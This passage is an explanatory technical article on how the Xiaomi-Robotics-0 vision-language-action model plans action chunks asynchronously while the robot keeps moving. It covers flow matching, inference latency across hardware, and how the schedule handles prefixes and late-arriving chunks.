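# Asynchronous inference in Xiaomi-Robotics-0: how the robot plans its next actions while still moving

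## Why a robot run by a large model pauses or jerks

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is a neural network that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "fold the towel". Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released it on 12 February 2026 with a technical report, downloadable trained weights (checkpoints) and the code for running them. On 27 April, it added code to its project page for adapting the model to new tasks (Xiaomi, 2026). Xiaomi posted six checkpoints, one from general training and five adapted to simulated benchmarks. A successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, followed in July.

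The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem that affects every large model controlling a moving machine. A network with billions of parameters takes a noticeable time to compute the robot's next actions. The robot stalls if it waits for the result. If it keeps moving and then switches to the new plan, that plan may not fit with the old one, and the arm jerks.

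### Chunks, control steps and latency

Roboticists call a network of this kind a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in camera images, an instruction and the current state of the robot's joints, and outputs actions. An action is a short list of numbers, for example target positions for each joint and gripper at one instant. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how delay affects robots, describes the usual design, in which a vision-language model interprets pictures and text together and feeds a second network that generates the motion. Xiaomi took the first part from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba. The second part is a diffusion transformer (DiT), and the two together have 4.7 billion parameters.

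The robot's controller carries out actions at a fixed rate, which on Xiaomi's robot is 30 a second, or one every 33.3 milliseconds. Most VLAs can't compute each action separately at that rate, so they output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions produced together. In Xiaomi's robot tests, a chunk holds 30 actions, or one second of movement. Robots often carry out only the first part of a chunk before replacing it, because the scene may have changed by the time the later actions run. Carrying out more of each chunk makes the robot slower to respond to changes, but replacing chunks more often creates more transitions between plans where something can go wrong.

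Inference latency is the delay between an observation and the chunk computed from it. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's computation, image preparation, and any network traffic between the robot and the computer that runs the model. The effect on control depends on how many control steps the delay spans. Xiaomi's model needs about 80 milliseconds, or 2.4 steps. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, takes 76 milliseconds on a robot with 20-millisecond control steps, so its delay spans more steps, 3.8.

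### How the model generates a chunk

The DiT produces its chunks by flow matching, a technique also used in image generation. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them over a few steps until they form a plausible sequence of actions.

To train the network, engineers take a recorded chunk of actions, a, from a demonstration and draw a set of random numbers, ε, of the same size. They then mix the two in a proportion set by a number τ between 0 and 1:

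ã^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. As τ grows, the mixture travels along a straight line from one to the other, and the velocity of that travel (the derivative with respect to τ) is a − ε. The network v_θ receives the mixture, the value of τ, the camera images o, the instruction l and the joint state s, and has to output this velocity. Training reduces the squared error:

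L(θ) = ‖v_θ(o, l, s, ã^τ, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

Cai and colleagues draw τ from a distribution that favours the noisier mixtures. In some papers, including *FASTER*, τ runs from actions to noise instead, which flips the sign of the velocity.

On the robot there is no recorded chunk to aim for. The computer draws fresh noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves a small distance in that direction, and repeats. With n steps, each update is

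ã^(τ+1/n) = ã^τ + (1/n) · v_θ(o, l, s, ã^τ, τ)

Xiaomi uses five steps. Suppose a chunk were a single number, the noise were −1 and the right action were 0.5. The ideal velocity is 1.5, so each step adds 0.3, and the value goes from −1 through −0.7, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 to 0.5. Real paths bend somewhat, because the paths to many recorded chunks can pass through the same noisy mixture, and the network learns the average of their velocities at that point.

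The network starts each plan from random noise, so two runs on almost the same image can give different plans. When the demonstrations contain two good ways to do something, a well-trained network can produce either, and the noise helps determine which.

### Stopping to compute

The simplest way to operate a VLA is synchronous execution, in which the robot carries out the first T_e actions of its chunk, stops, sends new images, and waits for the next chunk. If a robot with Xiaomi's latency ran 15 actions per chunk, it would move for half a second and then freeze for 80 milliseconds, so it would be still 14% of the time. *VLASH*, a paper from a laboratory at MIT, notes in its abstract that demonstration videos are often sped up 5 to 10 times to look smooth, and that the stalls are still noticeable.

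Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) object to pauses mainly because they change the robot's dynamics, and less because they waste time. Their paper, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced real-time chunking, the method from which Xiaomi's derives. People recorded the training demonstrations by steering the arms through a task without stopping after every chunk. An arm that keeps stopping moves with different speeds and accelerations, and whatever it holds behaves differently too. For example, a towel that an arm is flinging flat will sag if the arm freezes halfway. The network must then continue from situations that its training data barely cover, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift.

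Black and colleagues tested real robots on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Even after they subtracted the pauses from the measured time, the synchronous robot progressed more slowly than the one using real-time chunking, and it made more mistakes and retried more often. This is some evidence that pauses hurt performance beyond the time they take, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because real-time chunking also makes successive chunks agree with each other.

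Simulations by Wen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of pausing. They gave three VLAs tasks with moving targets and added artificial latency, extending each time limit so that a robot that paused could take as many actions as one that didn't. In one task, the arm had to drop a package of cream cheese into a basket moving at 10 centimetres a second. With 200 milliseconds of latency, pausing cut the arm's average approach speed by 34% for π0.5, the successor to π0, and the arm fell behind the basket. They then let the robot keep moving during inference, on a schedule that left the average age of its observations unchanged. Success rose from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for another open model, MolmoAct2. It rose only from 30% to 32% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, but that model also did poorly when the basket merely started from an unfamiliar place.

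In the same experiments, 200 milliseconds of latency changed the success rate by only a few percentage points when the targets moved slowly, at one millimetre a second. Lego bricks on a table stay still, so in a task like Xiaomi's brick sorting, the main effect of a pause is probably that the task takes longer.

Pausing also works only if the robot can hold its position. Many arms can, because their controllers accept target positions and keep the joints there. A robot under direct force control has no equivalent command for staying still. Black and colleagues therefore used force control in their simulated benchmark of throwing, catching and balancing, so that the simulated world keeps moving whether or not a new chunk is ready.

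### Switching plans in mid-movement

Asynchronous execution removes the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one, early enough that the new chunk arrives before the current one runs out. In the naive version, the robot skips the actions at the start of the new chunk whose time has already passed and continues from the first one still due.

Black and colleagues give the example of an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over the top. Between steps 3 and 4, the computer starts generating a new chunk from the latest observation. The new chunk is ready seven control steps later and takes the arm underneath. Either route would have worked if followed from start to finish. But by the time the new chunk is ready, the robot has followed the old one through action 10, and the arm is on its way over the obstacle. The naive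 controller then sends action 11 of the new chunk, which belongs to the path below. If the two positions were 10 centimetres apart, an arm with 33-millisecond control steps would have to move at 3 metres a second to reach the second in one step, which is unlike anything in its training data.

Part of the problem is that both plans are valid. Wang and colleagues describe two expert trajectories that coincide up to some moment and then diverge, each a reasonable way to continue from there. A chunk is a short excerpt from one such trajectory, and the naive method does nothing to ensure that the next chunk comes from the same one.

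A second mismatch arises even when only one route exists. Action 11 of the new chunk is right for an arm that has just carried out that chunk's opening actions, but during those seven steps the arm followed the old chunk, which the model had computed from an older image. The longer the latency, the further the arm can drift from where it would be if it had followed the new chunk. Synchronous execution largely avoids this mismatch because the arm stays where it was when the camera took the last image, although two successive chunks can still follow different routes.

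A jerk also makes the robot's later actions worse. Cai and colleagues warn that inconsistent chunks can push the robot into states outside its training distribution, and the next chunk then starts from one of those states.

How often this happens depends on the task. The schedule in Wen and colleagues' simulations was a naive one in which the robot simply skipped outdated actions, yet it brought π0.5 close to its zero-latency success both in the basket task and in pulling open a drawer on a moving cabinet. Those tasks probably involve few over-or-under choices. When the robot had to place a bowl on a moving plate, with only about 3 centimetres of tolerance around the centre, the same schedule did not reliably make up for the delay and sometimes lowered GR00T's success.

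### Averaging the two plans

One way to smooth out a sudden jump is to blend the old chunk with the new one. Temporal ensembling, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps recent chunks in memory and executes the average of the actions they contain for the current moment.

If the chunks agree apart from small errors, their average is a good action, perhaps better than either. Averaging fails when the chunks take different routes around the obstacle. If one chunk places the hand 10 centimetres above the centre of the obstacle and the other places it 10 centimetres below, the average places it at the centre. Averaging lowers the acceleration by steering the arm along a route that no demonstrator took.

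Black and colleagues tested temporal ensembling on a simulated benchmark of 12 tasks, with 2,048 trials per data point. It performed poorly throughout, even with no inference delay. The zero-delay result is the strongest evidence against the method because latency cannot explain it. Black and colleagues take this result as a sign that these tasks often have several valid actions whose average is invalid.

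The paper's results on real robots are more mixed. At the system's ordinary latency, averaging overlapping chunks (temporal ensembling) made asynchronous execution noticeably less jerky than plain switching, so the paper's baseline includes it. With a further 100 or 200 milliseconds of injected delay, both versions of temporal ensembling made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. One version computed a new chunk only every 25 actions. According to the paper's formula, its chunks no longer overlapped at the longest delay, so plain switching caused that failure, not averaging. The other version always had at least two overlapping chunks to average, and it also failed.

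### What a faster model can and cannot fix

Engineers can shorten the delay considerably by merging operations, compressing the weights or taking fewer flow-matching steps. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with a plain implementation of π0 that took over 100 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and reduced the time to 27.3 milliseconds with two cameras. That fits inside a 33.3-millisecond control step, and a robot gripper running their version caught a falling pen in every trial.

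The pause disappears only when the whole computation fits within one control step, the time between two ticks of the robot's clock. At 30 steps a second, that limit is 33.3 milliseconds. The optimised π0 needed 36.8 milliseconds with three cameras, and Xiaomi's robot has three cameras and a larger model. At 50 steps a second, the limit falls to 20 milliseconds. From the card's memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed, Ma and colleagues estimated that it would need at least 20.6 milliseconds to run π0 with two cameras. By that estimate, better programming alone could not get the same network under the limit on the same card. Black and colleagues note that, in general, such optimisations cannot reduce the time below that of one forward pass, a single run of the data through the network. While one pass takes longer than a control step, the robot must either wait or act on an older plan.

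Better hardware shortens inference. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, put π0's inference time at about 31 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 and about 6 on an H100, a data-centre chip. Few robots carry an H100, so most would have to send their images to one over a network. For π0 on a mobile robot, Black and colleagues cite a network delay of 13 milliseconds over a cable in perfect conditions. Adding 6 milliseconds of inference would use up nearly all of a 20-millisecond step. Smaller models also help, and *TurboVLA* (2026) reaches 32 runs a second on an RTX 4090. That timing starts with the images already in the card's memory and leaves out transfer and communication, so a complete control loop would be slower.

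Even a model that finishes inference within one control step can produce successive chunks that follow different routes. With no latency, each new chunk starts from the arm's current position, so the position doesn't jump, but the arm may still switch from the upper route to the lower one and back. Replacing chunks more often, as a fast model can, creates more opportunities for these switches. Xiaomi's model takes 80 milliseconds per inference, which is longer than two control steps, so the robot needs actions to carry out until each inference ends.

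## Running the model in 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card

During Xiaomi's 80-millisecond inference, most of the network's parameters do their work once, and only a small part runs repeatedly.

### From images to actions

The robot in Xiaomi's tests has a camera on each wrist and a third that views the whole scene. Software aligns all sensor readings to a common clock that ticks 30 times a second, using the measurement closest in time to each tick. The images and the instruction then go into Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, the vision-language part of the model. The joint state enters later, in the DiT.

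Qwen3-VL converts the images and words into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a patch of an image or a piece of text, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to other tokens, and the value is the information passed on to them. The graphics card's memory holds these keys and values in the KV cache, which supplies all the DiT's information about the scene and the instruction.

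The DiT itself handles a much shorter sequence. It has one token for the joint state, 30 for the actions in the chunk, and one learned extra token (an attention sink) that stabilises training. In every layer, each action token forms a query and compares it with two sets of keys, those in the cache and those of the DiT's own tokens. Shu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom-0*, a model built on Xiaomi's successor network, write out this calculation. Without the mask that hides some tokens from others, it is

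O = softmax(Q [K_C ; K_D]ᵀ / √d) [V_C ; V_D]

Q contains the queries of the action tokens, K_C and V_C are the cached keys and values, K_D and V_D are the keys and values of the DiT's own tokens, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, so each action token receives a weighted average of the values.

K_C and V_C stay the same throughout inference because the images and the instruction don't change while the DiT turns noise into actions. At each of the five flow-matching steps, the computer recalculates only the DiT's part. After the fifth step, the 30 action tokens hold the finished chunk.

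### Where the design saves time

Running the large vision-language part only once per plan saves the most time. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) timed seven VLAs on four kinds of hardware. In the fastest full-precision runs of π0.5 on an RTX 4090, each flow-matching step took 2.3 milliseconds and everything else, mainly the vision-language part, took 32. With π0.5's ten steps, the total is 55 milliseconds. Running the whole network at every step would take about 340 milliseconds.

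VLAs that write out their actions like text, one token at a time, need another pass through the language model for each new token. LLaVA-VLA, one of the models that Waseem and Hassan timed, has a 7-billion-parameter language model and generates 37 tokens to produce five actions. On the same card, it took between 0.7 and 1 second, depending on how the computer launched the work.

Xiaomi also made the DiT shallow, with 16 layers that each read the cache from one of the last 16 layers of the vision-language part. This saves time in the DiT but not in Qwen3-VL, where the signal still has to go through the early layers to reach the late ones. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the report on the successor, lists 36 layers for a vision-language part of 4.4 billion parameters, apparently the same size of Qwen3-VL. If the DiT had one layer for each of those, its five steps would take 180 layer passes instead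 of 80. Subtracting 4.4 billion from the total of 4.7 billion leaves roughly 0.3 billion parameters for the DiT.

Xiaomi reversed this choice in the successor, whose DiT has as many layers as the vision-language part but is narrower to keep it fast. The version closest in size to Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has a 604-million-parameter DiT. Xiaomi may have decided that the extra depth was worth some latency, but the two models differ in so many other ways, especially training data, that we can't tell from their results how much the shallow DiT hurt performance.

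The number of steps is easier to change. Going from ten steps to five would save π0.5 about 11 milliseconds at the speed above. But using fewer steps makes the path from noise to actions coarser. Waseem and Hassan list this among the changes that can reduce accuracy, so engineers have to retest each task. Still, five steps is no longer unusual. Physical Intelligence uses five in π0.7, and Waseem and Hassan ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 with four.

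### How plausible 80 milliseconds is

Cai and colleagues measured the 80 milliseconds on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 but do not break down what the timing includes. Readers can still check whether the number is reasonable.

A graphics card can't finish before it has read the model's weights from its memory. Ma and colleagues put the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth at 1.01 terabytes a second, so reading 4.7 billion two-byte weights once takes about 9 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer. Shu and colleagues estimate that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 performs 4.75 trillion operations per chunk, which would take about 30 milliseconds at the peak of 156 trillion operations a second that Waseem and Hassan measured on an RTX 4090. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has a smaller DiT, and the amount of work also depends on the number and size of the images, so 30 milliseconds is only a rough minimum for it. But 80 milliseconds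 is well above that, and a faster program could probably get closer.

Software can affect inference time more than the graphics card does. PyTorch, the toolkit in which researchers write most of these models, normally has the computer's main processor launch each small operation on the card separately. π0.5 requires about 13,000 launches per inference, and the card spends much of its time idle between them. Waseem and Hassan measured 250 milliseconds for π0.5 in this mode on an RTX 4090, and 55 milliseconds after compiling the program and replaying the launches as one recorded sequence. The main processor also affects speed. In the ordinary mode, each operation took about half as long on their H100 machine as on their RTX 4090 machine, partly because of the computer around the card. Xiaomi's model may therefore take more or less than 80 milliseconds on another desktop with an RTX 4090.

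### Thirty actions a second, at most 12.5 plans

Xiaomi's robot carries out 30 actions a second, but each inference takes 80 milliseconds, so the model can process new observations of the scene at most 12.5 times a second. If every inference starts on a tick of the 30 Hz clock, the limit falls to ten a second, because each inference has to wait for the third tick after the previous one started.

The actual rate depends on how many actions the robot carries out before it starts the next inference. If it starts one every 15 actions, the model receives new images twice a second. If a brick slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the robot may take up to 0.6 seconds to react, although the arm keeps receiving new commands during that time.

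Some comparisons use a third rate. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot models on compact computers, divides latency by the number of actions in the chunk. By that measure, Xiaomi's model takes 2.7 milliseconds per action, or 375 actions a second. Engineers can use this rate to check whether a model produces actions as fast as the robot uses them, and Xiaomi's model produces them many times faster. The rate doesn't measure how quickly the robot can react, and a longer chunk improves it even if the latency stays the same.

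### What fits in 24 gigabytes

The model's 4.7 billion parameters take up 9.4 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, which uses two bytes per parameter. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would still fit at four bytes per parameter (18.8 gigabytes), but reading them would take twice as long.

Measurements of the successor suggest that the cache and the intermediate results add little to the memory the weights need. Shu and colleagues recorded a peak of 10.4 gigabytes (9.7 gibibytes) for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Its 5.11 billion parameters take up 10.2 gigabytes at two bytes each and would take up 20.5 at four, so the weights must have been in a 16-bit format or something very close to it. That leaves only about 0.2 gigabytes for everything else. On the same basis, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would need less than 10 gigabytes, so a 12-gigabyte card might have room for it, though the model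 could run more slowly there.

The memory limit matters for larger models. The biggest variant of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has 10.5 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would leave 3 gigabytes free on an RTX 4090. The scaled-up π0 in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* has 16.7 billion parameters and doesn't fit. The same paper estimates that latency grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a model that barely fits would also be considerably slower.

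### Comparison with other models

Published latencies are hard to compare because each paper times a different part of the process. Black and colleagues report that π0 takes 46 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 just to compute the cache, before any flow-matching step. Ma and colleagues ran the whole of π0 in 36.8 milliseconds with three cameras, while Physical Intelligence's own software took 67.6. However, they tested with an empty instruction and didn't count the time spent resizing images. Compared with these figures, 80 milliseconds looks ordinary for a larger network like Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

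Physical Intelligence's robots don't depend on a consumer card. For the training-time version of real-time chunking, the company reported 108 milliseconds end to end, including network time, with the model on a remote H100. *π0.7* (2026) gives 38 milliseconds on one H100 for the simplest form of that model, which is the closest match to Xiaomi's set-up because it uses three cameras, five steps and a vision-language part of about 4 billion parameters. Xiaomi's 80 milliseconds is 2.1 times as long, but in Waseem and Hassan's tests the H100 was 3.6 times as fast as their RTX 4090 at arithmetic and 3.8 times as fast at reading memory. Xiaomi's model is therefore fast for its hardware, unless its cameras supply much less data or its timing leaves more out.

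Like Xiaomi's model, GR00T N1.7 uses a Qwen3-VL to feed a DiT, but its Qwen3-VL is smaller, at 2 billion parameters. Waseem and Hassan's measurements for it on an RTX 4090, with only the DiT compiled, add up to about 84 milliseconds. *PhyAI* (2026) introduces faster software for running such models. It reports that GR00T N1.7 takes 47 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, the next generation of consumer card, with NVIDIA's own program and 21 with the new software.

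The one outside measurement of a Xiaomi model on other hardware comes from Shu and colleagues, who timed Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at 133 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card with 72 gigabytes of memory. That model's deeper DiT probably explains some of the difference from Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 80 milliseconds. It is impossible to say how much, because the cards were different and Shu and colleagues had no record of the numerical precision or of where the timing started and stopped.

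| Model | Hardware | Latency | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | RTX 4090 | 80 ms | 5 steps; no breakdown of the timing | Cai and colleagues |
| π0 | RTX 4090 | 36.8 ms | 3 cameras, 10 steps; without image resizing | Ma and colleagues |
| π0.5 | RTX 4090 | 55 ms compiled, 250 ms not | 10 steps; without image preparation | Waseem and Hassan |
| GR00T N1.7 | RTX 4090 | about 84 ms | 4 steps; without image preparation | Waseem and Hassan |
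| GR00T N1.7 | RTX 5090 | 21 ms optimised, 47 ms official | single request | *PhyAI* |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RTX PRO 5000 | 133 ms | 5 steps, 16 actions per chunk | Shu and colleagues |
| π0.7 | H100 | 38 ms | 3 cameras, 5 steps; up to 127 ms with extra inputs | *π0.7* |

### A desktop card on a robot

The RTX 4090 is a consumer card for desktop gaming computers, so a laboratory can get one without renting a data centre. Waseem and Hassan say that it is heavy, draws a lot of power and wasn't designed for robots. This hardly matters for arms at a workbench, since a desktop computer can stand next to them, but a battery-powered robot that carries the card must also power it. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) lists a rated power of 575 watts for the RTX 5090 and 130 watts for the Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots.

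Thor has plenty of memory, 128 gigabytes, but reads it at only 273 gigabytes a second. Reading Xiaomi's 9.4 gigabytes of weights once would take 34 milliseconds, longer than a control step. *PhyAI* reports that the smaller GR00T N1.7 took 133 milliseconds on Thor with NVIDIA's program and 95 with the optimised one, while *VLA-HWBench* reports a median of 119. If latency grows in proportion to size, Xiaomi's model, whose vision-language part is twice as large, might need 200 milliseconds or more, or at least six control steps. That is a guess from a related model, and good software could make the latency lower.

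Whether such a delay would hurt depends on the task. *Offload or Overload* (2026) describes a robot that picks up a roll of tape, passes it from one hand to the other and puts it in a box. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials both on a data-centre card, with a latency of about 60 milliseconds, and on Thor, with 144 milliseconds. On the older Jetson AGX Orin, with 440 milliseconds, success fell to 30%. So for a task like this, moving from a desktop card to Thor might not lower the success rate.

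*Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) compared several computers running π0.5 on a real arm. The arm finished soonest with the RTX 4090, but the whole task used the least energy with Thor. Computers less powerful than Thor are probably too slow for a model the size of Xiaomi's. In *RTPolicy* (2026), π0.5 was too slow to be practical on a 25-watt Jetson Orin NX, and Xiaomi's network is larger.

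### Training needs far more than one card

The 80 milliseconds don't include training. Cai and colleagues ran 40,000 steps of general training with 32,768 examples per step, or about 1.3 billion in total. Adapting the model to the robot took another 40,000 steps for the Lego task and 80,000 for the towel task, with 2,048 examples per step.

Training also needs more memory than inference. Besides the weights, it stores a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every parameter (Xiaomi used AdamW). At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, that comes to about 75 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, three times what an RTX 4090 holds. Shu and colleagues, working outside Xiaomi, adapted Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to a simulated benchmark in 18,000 steps, using 32 workstation cards with 72 gigabytes each and the same 2,048 examples per step as Xiaomi. Smaller batches would need fewer cards.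 But the model needs some adaptation to work well on a new robot, and that is far harder to do on a single RTX 4090 than running a finished checkpoint.

### Delays outside the model

The model's computation is only part of the time between an event and the robot's response. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may capture an event up to 33 milliseconds after it happens. The computer then has to resize the images and copy them to the card. Waseem and Hassan found that preparing images on their RTX 4090 machine typically took 6 milliseconds, and from 1 to 9 depending on the model. Ma and colleagues got the resizing alone below 0.06 milliseconds by choosing a suitable camera resolution and writing the code by hand. The arm also needs time to act on a command.

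In a fast system, these delays make up most of the reaction time. Ma and colleagues' pen-catching robot computed its plans in 27.3 milliseconds, but they describe its full reaction time only as under 200 milliseconds. With further optimisation, *TurboVLA* reached 7.4 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, and the paper names sensing, communication and the motors as the likely limits beyond that point. Xiaomi's model takes 80 milliseconds to compute, which is still a large share of the delay, so a faster version would make the robot more responsive.

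Latency also varies from one inference to the next, but Cai and colleagues give only a single number. In Shu and colleagues' test of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the mean was 133 milliseconds and 95% of inferences finished within 139. *VLA-HWBench* found a similarly small spread for most models on Thor, but OpenVLA-OFT had a median of 250 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 360. At 80 milliseconds, Xiaomi-Robotics-0's chunk is ready 20 milliseconds before the third tick of the robot's clock. If its latency varied in proportion to Xiaomi-Robotics-1's, 95% of chunks would be delayed by no more than a few milliseconds. If it varied as much as OpenVLA-OFT's, the slowest 5% of inferences would take 115 milliseconds or more and miss the third tick, so the robot would need a fourth action from its old chunk.

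## How planning and movement overlap

Asynchronous execution removes the pause only if the software starts each inference early enough and enters the new chunk at the right step.

Neither the technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* nor its project page gives a value for T_e, the step at which the next inference starts. The value can't be determined from the checkpoints Xiaomi has posted, because none is for the robot that sorted bricks and folded towels. The training code was released in April with a different task, packing earbuds into their cases, so its settings may not match those of the earlier tests. The examples below assume T_e = 15, half of a 30-action chunk. Black and colleagues describe about half a chunk as a typical choice.

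### One cycle, step by step

The actions in a chunk are numbered 0 to 29. When action 15 is due, the software collects the latest images and joint readings and starts the next inference. Meanwhile, the arm carries out actions 15, 16 and 17 of the current chunk.

The robot can switch chunks only on a tick of its clock, so the inference time of 80 milliseconds, or 2.4 steps, rounds up to 3 steps. The arm will therefore carry out steps 15, 16 and 17 of the old chunk whatever the new plan contains. The software gives these three actions to the model as the action prefix, the fixed start of the new chunk. In general, the prefix runs from step T_e to step T_e + Δt_c − 1 of the current chunk, where Δt_c is the length of the prefix.

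Step 0 of the new chunk corresponds to the tick when inference started, which was step 15 of the old chunk. Steps 15, 16 and 17 of the old chunk therefore cover the same ticks as steps 0, 1 and 2 of the new one. The arm has already carried out the old chunk's actions for those ticks when the new chunk takes over, so it starts the new chunk at step 3, or in general at step Δt_inf.

| Time since the inference started | Old chunk | New chunk | What happens |
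|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | step 15 | step 0 | The arm carries out old step 15 |
| 33 ms | step 16 | step 1 | The arm carries out old step 16 |
| 67 ms | step 17 | step 2 | The arm carries out old step 17; the new chunk is ready at 80 ms |
| 100 ms | step 18 | step 3 | The arm switches to new step 3 |
| 133 to 467 ms | steps 19–29 | steps 4–14 | The arm follows the new chunk |
| 500 ms | none left | step 15 | The next inference starts; the arm carries out new step 15 |

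From then on, the robot uses 15 actions from each chunk, steps 3 to 17 counting from zero. The first three steps repeat earlier actions, and the robot discards the last 12. The graphics card computes for 80 of every 500 milliseconds.

If the robot started the new chunk at step 0 instead, the arm would move backwards. Suppose the hand travels 1 centimetre per step, or 30 centimetres a second. After old step 17, new step 0 would send it back 2 centimetres, to where it was at old step 15.

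The robot has no previous chunk when it starts up, so it must wait for the first one. Xiaomi's training includes prefixes of length zero, which fits this case.

Some robots need a further conversion. Xiaomi used the same asynchronous training to adapt the successor model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, to new tasks. Each of its arm actions is a target relative to the hand's position and orientation at the time of the observation. If the hand was at the 20-centimetre mark when the cameras took the old images, and the target for old step 15 is at 32 centimetres, the old chunk contains that target as +12. If the hand has reached 31 centimetres by the time of the new images, the same target is now +1. The software has to convert the whole prefix this way, or the model would start from a movement that the arm isn't making.

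### Keeping the steps aligned

Matching steps by number works only if a step lasts the same amount of time in the training data, in both chunks and on the robot. This is why Xiaomi places all sensor readings on one 30 Hz timeline. A small error remains, because the nearest picture from a camera taking 30 pictures a second can be up to 17 milliseconds away from a point on that timeline. In that time, a hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 5 millimetres.

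A larger error would shift the whole plan. If the images were one step older than their label, the model would plan for the scene at old step 14, and the robot would carry out every new action one step late. The arm's position in the images would also not match the joint readings.

### Limits on the schedule

Xiaomi requires the prefix to last at least as long as inference (Δt_c ≥ Δt_inf). If it were shorter, the arm would carry out old actions that weren't in the model's input, and the new chunk would continue from a movement that never took place.

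The old chunk must also contain enough actions to fill the prefix, so T_e + Δt_c ≤ T. With T = 30, the next inference can start no later than step 27 for a prefix of 3, or step 24 for a prefix of 6. T_e also has a lower limit, because one inference must finish before the next can start on the same card. If inference takes 80 milliseconds, T_e can therefore range from 3 to 27.

Black and colleagues give the same limits for real-time chunking, d ≤ s ≤ H − d, where d is the delay in steps, s is the number of actions the robot carries out per chunk and H is the chunk length. They round the delay down, so 80 milliseconds would count as 2 steps. The schedule is still the same, because they assign the action the robot sends at the moment of the observation to the previous step.

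### When a chunk arrives late

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* does not specify what the robot does when a new chunk of actions arrives late. Suppose one inference takes 150 milliseconds, or 4.5 steps. The new chunk then arrives while the arm is carrying out step 19 of the old chunk. The next action due is step 20 of the old chunk, which corresponds to step 5 of the new one.

With a prefix of 3, the model planned for the arm to follow old steps 15 to 17 and then new steps 3 and 4. But the new chunk wasn't ready, so the arm carried out old steps 18 and 19 instead. If the new plan moves the arm sideways by 1 centimetre per step from step 3 onwards, step 5 is 3 centimetres to the side. The arm has to cover that distance in one control step, at 90 centimetres a second instead of 30, which is the kind of jerk the prefix is meant to prevent.

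If the robot entered the late chunk at step 3, it would start with an action that was due 67 milliseconds earlier. The arm would move back along its path and then follow the rest of the plan two steps late. The software therefore has to measure how long the inference took and use that time to choose the entry step.

A prefix of 6 actions covers old steps 15 to 20. The arm carries out old steps 15 to 19 while it waits for the new chunk, then enters that chunk at step 5, which repeats old step 20. The first new action follows at step 6, and the movement stays continuous.

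Six is also the longest prefix in Xiaomi's training, which picks lengths from 0 to 6 and so prepares the model for delays of up to 200 milliseconds. A model of this size might need 200 milliseconds or more on a Jetson AGX Thor, which would leave no margin.

If an inference takes longer than the prefix covers, the arm can keep moving until the old chunk runs out. With T_e = 15, the old chunk has 15 actions left when the inference starts, enough for 500 milliseconds. With T_e = 27, it has only three, enough for 100 milliseconds, so the arm would pause again during a 150-millisecond inference. Starting inference earlier leaves more time for it to finish, but the model has to run more often.

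The real-time chunking program of Black and colleagues adapts to varying delays. It keeps a list of recent delays and uses the longest as its estimate for the next inference. One slow inference therefore keeps the estimate high until that delay drops off the list. When the new chunk is ready, the program switches to it immediately, using the number of actions carried out during inference to find the right entry step. Xiaomi's model could use the same rule for delays of up to six steps, since its training covers every prefix length up to six.

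### How much time the overlap saves

A synchronous robot that carries out 15 actions and then waits for the next chunk needs 580 milliseconds per cycle, while the asynchronous robot needs 500. If both make the same movements, removing the pauses makes the robot 16% faster (580/500 = 1.16).

The gain from asynchronous inference depends on how often the synchronous robot would have stopped. With a delay of 2.4 steps, the gain is 2.4/T_e, where T_e is the number of actions executed per chunk. This is 24% for 10 actions per chunk and 8% for all 30. The 8% figure applies to a synchronous robot that uses its whole chunk. An asynchronous robot has to start the next inference by step 27 so that new actions are ready before the chunk runs out.

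A measurement from Physical Intelligence fits this calculation. In a match-lighting run, Black and colleagues' robot performed the same motion 20% faster with real-time chunking than with synchronous execution. The synchronous robot moved for 500 milliseconds at a time, in 25 actions of 20 milliseconds each. The model took 76 milliseconds and the network another 10 to 20. Without any added delay, the pauses should therefore add 17% to 19% to the time spent moving, or 20% if the robot also waits for the next 20-millisecond tick.

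The number of finished items per minute can rise by more or less than this. Pauses can disturb a movement, so removing them may also prevent mistakes, but an asynchronous robot that misses more grasps would lose some of the time it gained.

### Smooth movement and quick reactions

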